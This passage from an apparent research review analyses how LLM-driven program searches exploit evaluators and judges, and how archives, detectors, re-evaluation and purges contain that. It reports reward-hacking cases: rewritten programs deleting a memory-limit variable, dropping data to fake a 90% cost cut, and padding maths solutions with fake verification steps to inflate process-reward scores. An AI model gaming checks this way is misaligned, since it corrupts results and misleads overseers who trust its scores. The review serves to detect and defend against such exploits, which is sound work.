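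Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side. Two experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the authors' on 50 examples, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each evaluator found one question less obvious than the other.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
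|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed with each other on 60% of examples, and the two judges agreed on 52%. Pairs of one expert and one judge agreed on only 22% to 40%. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the papers it had read.

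The judges' preference comes partly from the design, which included five questions from GPT-5.5 and one from the authors. If a judge ranked six equally good questions at random, one of GPT-5.5's would come first 83% of the time, so Gemini's 82% doesn't prove a bias towards machine-written questions. The reconstructed questions also benefit from hindsight, because they come from research that worked well enough to publish. Still, a judge that shared the experts' standards should have placed the authors' question first much more often than 8% or 18% of the time.

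Gemini's judgments were closer to the experts' when it was given a more specific instruction. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked it to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3, and it gave the authors' questions 0.47 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55. Embeddings could not detect that the models' questions were narrower, since the authors' questions were slightly more similar to the background papers.

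The kind of judgement probably explains some of the difference between the last two studies. GPT-5 could read every earlier attempt it had to compare a program with, whereas deciding whether a research question is obvious requires knowing what specialists in the field would already have thought of.

### Agreement on samples and reliability under selection

Even a correlation of 0.732 would not show that a judge is safe to use as a reward, because Bhushan and colleagues measured it on attempts by agents that were trying to win competitions, not to score well with the judge. A search that uses the judge as its reward returns the candidates the judge rates highest, and these can be either good or overrated.

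Ordinary rating errors do limited damage. Suppose the ratings and true quality of candidates are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.73. The top-rated of 1,000 random candidates will have a rating about 3.2 standard deviations above average and a true quality about 2.4 above average, so it is still a good choice even though its rating is too high.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one candidate in 2,000 is worthless but contains a phrase that earns it the highest possible rating. A sample of 300, the size used to test GPT-5, has an 86% chance of containing no such candidate, so the measured correlation would probably be just as high. A search through 10,000 candidates has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and would rank it first. In an archive, the candidate's descendants can inherit the phrase, which can then become more common than one in 2,000.

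There is little direct evidence on whether models' ratings still match people's when those ratings are used for selection. Bradley and colleagues found that human ratings stopped rising with the model's among the texts it scored highest, but the range was tiny. RQ-Bench involved selection from only five questions, and the experts didn't rate the rejected ones, so they may have preferred one of those. The longest of these tests is Agarwal and colleagues' search for hypotheses that a model rated as interesting. It gave no sign that the search had exploited errors in the model's ratings, or that following those ratings had helped.

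A proper test would run a search that uses the judge's ratings as its reward. At several points, people would rate the candidates the judge currently rates highest, mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which are which. If the judge's ratings kept rising after the human ratings had levelled off, the search would be finding candidates that the judge overrates. Bhushan and colleagues suggest using their novelty measure as a bonus in future agents, and this test would show how large that bonus can be before the search starts to exploit the measure's errors.

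## Whether archives contain exploits or spread them

When a search first finds an exploit, its archive is still full of programs that do the intended task. There are two hypotheses about what happens to these programs if the archive is divided into cells.

Under the containment hypothesis, an exploit occupies one cell and legitimate programs keep the rest. This should happen if the exploit always produces the same behaviour. Suppose a grid sorts text compressors by output size. A program that exploits the score by writing an empty file always falls into the cell for the smallest output, and so do any copies that also write an empty file.

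Under the spread hypothesis, copies of the exploit take over one cell after another. They then keep out programs without the exploit, because MAP-Elites replaces the program in a cell only with one that scores higher. This should happen if the exploit works with any behaviour. The missing slice in the KV cache programs, for example, works with any rule for rating tokens. The kernel exploit may be another example, because a kernel can return a leftover answer for any operation.

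### A toy archive with 100 cells

A toy model shows how fast an exploit of the second kind could spread. Its settings are invented and simple:

- All 100 cells are full. One holds an exploit that outscores every honest program.
- At each step, the search picks a parent from the 100 cells, each with the same chance.
- A child of an exploit keeps the exploit half the time. An honest parent never produces one.
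- The child lands in a random cell. If it has the exploit, it replaces an honest occupant, and if it is honest, it can't replace an exploit.

If exploits hold *k* cells, the expected number of cells they gain in the next step is

$$\frac{k}{100}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\left(1-\frac{k}{100}\right)$$

The three factors are the chances that the parent has the exploit, that the child keeps it, and that the child lands in a cell without an exploit. Exploits therefore spread logistically, slowly at first, fastest when half the cells contain exploits, and slowly again when few cells without them remain.

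| Steps after the first exploit | Cells with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 500 | 11 |
| 920 | 50 |
| 1,400 | 92 |

If the spread follows a smooth curve, an exploit takes 200 × ln 99, or about 920, steps to go from 1 cell to 50. If the steps are random, the average is about 1,030, because early on the search often goes a long time without picking the only exploit.

A greedy search, which always builds on its highest scorer, uses the exploit as the parent at every step from the start. In the toy archive, only about 137 of the first 920 parents have the exploit. The archive therefore confines the exploit for several hundred steps and then spreads it. Many runs are too short for the exploit to spread. After 100 iterations, in runs such as those that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, it would hold about two cells.

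Most systems don't choose parents uniformly, however, and favouring high scorers makes the exploit spread faster.

| Chance of choosing a given exploit as parent | Steps from 1 cell to 50 |
|---|---|
| Same as for an honest program | 920 |
| Twice as high | 530 |
| Ten times as high | 215 |
| Always choose an exploit | 137 |

The second row is close to the limit that ShinkaEvolve's parent rule places on an exploit's advantage over a median program with the same number of children.

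Real archives differ from the model in ways that could change these numbers in either direction. A child usually resembles its parent, so it tends to land in the same cell or a nearby one, which slows the spread. Some exploits also work with only a few behaviours, so they can spread only to the cells for those behaviours. But a very small exploit may survive far more than half of all edits, and the search can discover the same exploit more than once, as happened in the KV cache runs.

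In the model, the exploit has the highest score in the archive as soon as it appears. Someone who inspected the best program every 100 steps would usually find the exploit while it occupied only one or two cells.

### Lucky elites

A program can also hold a cell because its score was lucky. Many evaluators are noisy, for example because they time programs on a busy computer, and a search that keeps the highest scores tends to keep ones that noise has inflated.

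Suppose 10,000 programs have the same true quality, and each score includes a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a search keeps only the top scorer, that program is overrated by about 3.9 on average. An archive that sorts the programs into 100 cells of 100 and keeps the top scorer in each has 100 elites, which are overrated by about 2.5 on average. The typical elite is less overrated than the single winner, but the archive keeps 100 overrated programs instead of one. Its highest-scoring elite is the same program the first search would have kept, so it is still overrated by about 3.9 on average.

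An elite with a lucky score can keep better programs out of its cell. If the elite is overrated by 2.5 and a newcomer's true quality is 1 higher, the newcomer wins the cell only if its own score is too high by more than 1.5, which happens about 7% of the time. If the search scored both programs afresh, the newcomer would win 76% of the time.

This is a known problem with MAP-Elites on noisy tasks. The usual remedy is re-evaluation, scoring a program several times and using the average or median. Averaging four scores halves the standard deviation of the error. With the same budget of 10,000 evaluations, the search could test only 25 programs per cell, but each elite would be overrated by about 1.0 instead of 2.5. To save evaluations, a system can re-score only the elites and the programs that are about to replace them.

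Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Let the Barbarians In*, which tested OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third system, GEPA, on ten problems in computer systems research. One task was to control congestion in a simulated network where traffic started at slightly random times. GEPA, which first requires a new program to improve on a small sample of tests, rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. ShinkaEvolve's results varied widely between identical runs. OpenEvolve handled the noise best, and the paper credits its varied population with averaging the noise out. But keeping the highest score in each cell favours programs with lucky errors instead of averaging the errors out. Cheng and colleagues also recommend using the median of several evaluations, which addresses the problem directly.

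Re-evaluation helps distinguish lucky programs from exploits. A lucky program will probably score lower the second time, whereas the KV cache programs that kept every token would have scored about the same each time. A lucky elite can keep better programs out of its own cell, but its luck doesn't spread in the way the toy model describes, because the evaluator makes a fresh error on each child. If a score is still surprisingly high after several evaluations, luck probably isn't the reason, and somebody should check whether the program is an exploit.

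### Barring exploits from parenthood

The most direct way to stop an exploit from spreading is to prevent any program that contains it from being used as a parent. Vesper, the system from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses a second agent to look for exploits and excludes the programs that agent flags from the pool of parents.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, who built Vesper, tested it on the same task as ShinkaEvolve, packing 26 circles into a square. They ran it with and without the detector, and varied whether the agents writing the programs could look up earlier attempts in a database. Every version had a budget of 40 million tokens and ran twice. The detector always used GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the weaker of the two models they tried for writing programs. After the runs without a detector, they discarded scores above 3, because the best known arrangements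 score about 2.636.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Detector | Best score | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | on | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | off | 2.63599 | no detector |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | on | 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | off | 2.63599 | no detector |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | on | 2.62721 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | off | 2.63586 | no detector |
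| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | on | 2.61232 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | off | 2.63598 | no detector |

The table in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper doesn't show that the detector improved the results with the stronger model, although they write that it did. The best score was the same with and without the detector when there was no database, and lower with the detector when there was one. One reason may be that checking programs used tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer of them. A benefit would also be hard to see on this task, because three of the four versions with the stronger model reached the same score.

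In the runs with the stronger model and no detector, programs with scores above ten billion entered the pool. Vesper draws 70% of its parents from the top fifth by score, so these programs should have had many children. It also copies the top programs from each of its five islands to neighbouring islands after every 50 programs, so an exploit could have reached all five within 200 programs. These runs still found legitimate arrangements as good as any in the table, although Ishibashi and colleagues predict that an exploit which dominates the choice of parents makes the rest of the search meaningless.

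There are at least two possible explanations. The runs may have found their best arrangements before the exploits took over, or the other 30% of parents, which come from lower scorers, may have preserved lines of descent without exploits. A count of exploits over time would help decide between these explanations, but Ishibashi and colleagues don't report one for the runs without a detector. Vesper has islands but no grid of cells, so these results can't show whether cells keep an exploit from spreading.

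The share of flagged programs rose from 7.8% to 16.6% when agents could consult the database. Agents may have picked up exploits from the records of earlier attempts, but with two runs per version, the difference could easily be chance.

Which exploits a detector misses matters more than its average accuracy. If it fails to recognise an exploit once, it will probably fail to recognise the copies, and the exploit will spread almost as if there were no detector. If its mistakes were random, a detector that caught 90% of exploits in the toy model would increase the time an exploit takes to spread from 1 cell to 50 from 920 steps to about 9,200. Because a detector can miss the same exploit repeatedly, the 0% in the table for the weaker model is not proof that it wrote no exploits, though its scores in runs without a detector were also plausible.

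In an archive with cells, the system has to remove an exploit from its cell as well as stop selecting it as a parent. Otherwise, the exploit will keep out legitimate programs with lower scores.

### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

How often exploits arise depends partly on how much of a program the language model may change. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were much more frequent and harder to notice when the model rewrote the whole file than when it made small edits that replaced selected passages.

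In one task, the program had to place language models on graphics processors without exceeding a memory limit. The model rewriting the program deleted the variable that held the limit. The new program caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In another task, the program had to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers, and the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a route. One rewritten program left out some of the data and appeared to cut the cost by 90%.

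Cheng and colleagues don't give counts for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear. They advise first removing any code from the file that the model has no reason to change, then starting with small edits and switching to rewrites only when the search needs programs with more varied structures. The advice about rewrites is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much variety a rewrite adds.

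They also write that the memory limit would have been safe under small edits, because it could sit outside the region the model may edit. That holds only if the software enforces the boundary. In Poudel and colleagues' long KV cache run, OpenEvolve applied small edits anywhere in the file, including the part that comments marked as locked. Their first two exploits were in editable code and required deleting only five characters, so a limit on the size of edits would not have stopped them.

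The size of the edits also affects both chances in the toy model. A small edit usually leaves an existing exploit in place, but the child will often land in its parent's cell because the two programs are similar. A rewrite is more likely to move the child to a distant cell, but it may drop the exploit. An exploit should spread fastest through an archive when it is a short passage that the language model copies into programs that otherwise differ widely. Prompts that ask the language model to combine two programs might have this effect, because it can take the exploit from one and the behaviour from the other.

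A designer can add variety without giving the model more freedom to change things. Cheng and colleagues tried this in OpenEvolve on a task where the program reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The score never rose above 0.74 when every island started from the same program, but it reached 0.7755 when the islands started from programs with different structures. People can inspect a handful of starting programs before the run, but they can't inspect hundreds of rewrites that way.

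### Using an archive to look for exploits

Researchers can also use an archive to test an evaluator, by searching for exploits on purpose and keeping the most serious one of each kind. Shihab and Afrin (2026) did this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* for models that score each step of a maths solution. Other systems use such scores to choose between solutions or to train a model.

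One study started from correct solutions and used MAP-Elites to search for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall score. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes. The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the overall score was the average of its scores for all steps. On a set of 120 solutions, the search found 44 exploits in 10 cells. The largest score increase was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

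These exploits worked by padding. The edit changed the answer and then added fluent steps that claimed to verify it. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r*, and the edit adds *m* steps with an average of *u*, the overall average rises by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(u-r)$$

For example, if four steps average 0.6 and the edit adds four that average 0.9, the overall score rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Scoring by the lowest step instead of the average prevents this, because adding steps can't raise the minimum. The search found only one exploit against the minimum, though it found 19 on a harder set of problems, all with small gains.

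Shihab and Afrin show how much safety the share of cells covered by a stress test can guarantee. They built an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew the severity of each cell's worst exploit, scaled so that the highest severity in the grid was 1. They then let MAP-Elites explore the grid and reduced the severity of every cell it found to about 0.017 to simulate a repair.

| Cells found and repaired | Worst severity remaining |
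|---|---|
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |

With 96% of cells repaired, the average severity is at most 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.616, or about 0.04, and at most 4% of cells are still serious. But the worst cell remains at 0.616, and the share of repaired cells alone can't give a useful bound on it. Bounding the worst case requires knowing how far any possible exploit can be from the nearest repaired one, and how much severity can change over that distance.

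The worst case matters for program search because a search for the highest score will probably find the remaining loophole if it runs long enough.

A stress test also needs an independent way to tell that a result is wrong. Shihab and Afrin could compare each final answer with the correct one. In program search, anyone who had such a check would normally build it into the evaluator, which would remove the loophole. Stress tests are therefore most useful when the check takes too long to run on every program, as the exact distance calculation for quantum codes did at the start of Cruz-Benito and colleagues' project.

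### Searches with and without an archive

None of these studies traced an exploit through the same program search run with and without an archive, and possibly no published experiment has. Vesper comes close on one point, since it compares searches with and without a filter, but every version has the same islands.

Shihab and Afrin's comparison of search methods comes closest to a direct test. With 45 evaluations per solution, MAP-Elites found exploits in 40% of the cells, a search for the single most serious exploit found them in 12%, and random edits and an exhaustive check of the grid both reached 48%. This suggests that an archive leads a search to more kinds of exploit, though perhaps only because the search doesn't concentrate on one kind. The search was also looking for exploits, so the results are a poor guide to how often a search for good programs would find them, or whether copies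 of them would evict honest programs.

It would not be hard to test whether archives contain exploits or spread them. Researchers could leave a known loophole in an evaluator and run the search with a grid, with an archive of the same size that keeps the highest scorers, and with only the best program. A second evaluator without the loophole would score every program without influencing the search. Researchers could then measure how many slots the exploit filled over time and how good the best program that didn't use it was. The Core War comparison lacked the same-size archive as a control.

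### Purging an exploit's descendants

After someone finds an exploit, fixing the evaluator corrects only the scores it gives from then on. The archive still contains the old scores of the exploit and its copies, which no legitimate program can beat. Somebody has to clean or purge the archive before the search continues.

Reliable tracing of exploits through an archive requires a record of ancestry like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes a similar record, a tree of programs that also stores the language model's reasoning for each one. A program that combines two others can inherit an exploit from either. *Frontis-MA1* accounts for this by counting a program as a child of every program that contributed to it.

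Ancestry doesn't show every route by which an exploit can spread, because the language model can also copy one from the example programs in its prompt. ShinkaEvolve chooses these examples partly at random. Tracing such a copy requires a record of every program that appeared in each prompt. If agents can search the database, as in Vesper, the record must also include what they looked up.

A purge could go as follows:

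1. Stop the run and add the missing check to the evaluator. Confirm that it rejects the exploit and still accepts programs known to be honest.
2. Run the check on every stored program on every island. The search may have discovered the exploit more than once, so checking only the descendants of the first case could miss some.
3. Remove the programs that fail, or repair them and score them again.
4. Use the record to find programs that pass but had a failing program as a parent or an example, and inspect a sample of them for variants that the check misses.
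5. Fill the empty cells with the best honest programs from the log.
6. Delete summaries and advice that a language model wrote from the exploit's results, and reset any statistics that its score inflated, such as the rates used to choose between models.

Deleting every descendant would be simpler than steps 2 to 4, but it would also discard good programs. In the first 920 steps of the toy model, exploits have about 137 children, and half of these children no longer contain the exploit. Some of that half may be useful, as may their descendants.

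Repairing an exploit can also be better than deleting it, since the rest of the program may be good. When Poudel and colleagues repaired their first two exploits, one still did about as well as several published methods, though the other did badly. Cheng and colleagues found that repair can also help programs that fail for reasons other than exploits. One program exceeded its 600-second time limit, but after an automatic repair it finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best of its run.

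The amount of computing the second step needs depends on the check. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, about 12% of 1,500 proposals, or roughly 180 programs, passed all the tests. Counting the tokens that each program keeps would take little computing, because it doesn't require scoring the language model's answers. If the fix changes how the evaluator measures quality, every program needs a full new evaluation, which could take a substantial part of the original computing budget.

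Step 5 is possible only if the system kept the programs that the archive rejected or replaced. Standard MAP-Elites loses the legitimate programs that the exploit replaced unless a log preserved their code. With a complete log, software can replay the run by submitting all the programs that pass the check to an empty archive in their original order. Storing the code of a few thousand programs takes little disk space. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the problem by never deleting a working agent. A replay can't recover the legitimate programs that the search would have written if it had not used some of its steps on the exploit.

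The alternative is to restore a copy of the archive saved before the exploit appeared. This also removes summaries, statistics and copied passages, including any that nobody has noticed, but it loses all the legitimate work done since. At the end of Poudel and colleagues' long run, going back to the good program from iteration 1073 would have meant repeating 427 of the 1,500 iterations. They did not continue the search, and none of the other projects reports purging an archive either.
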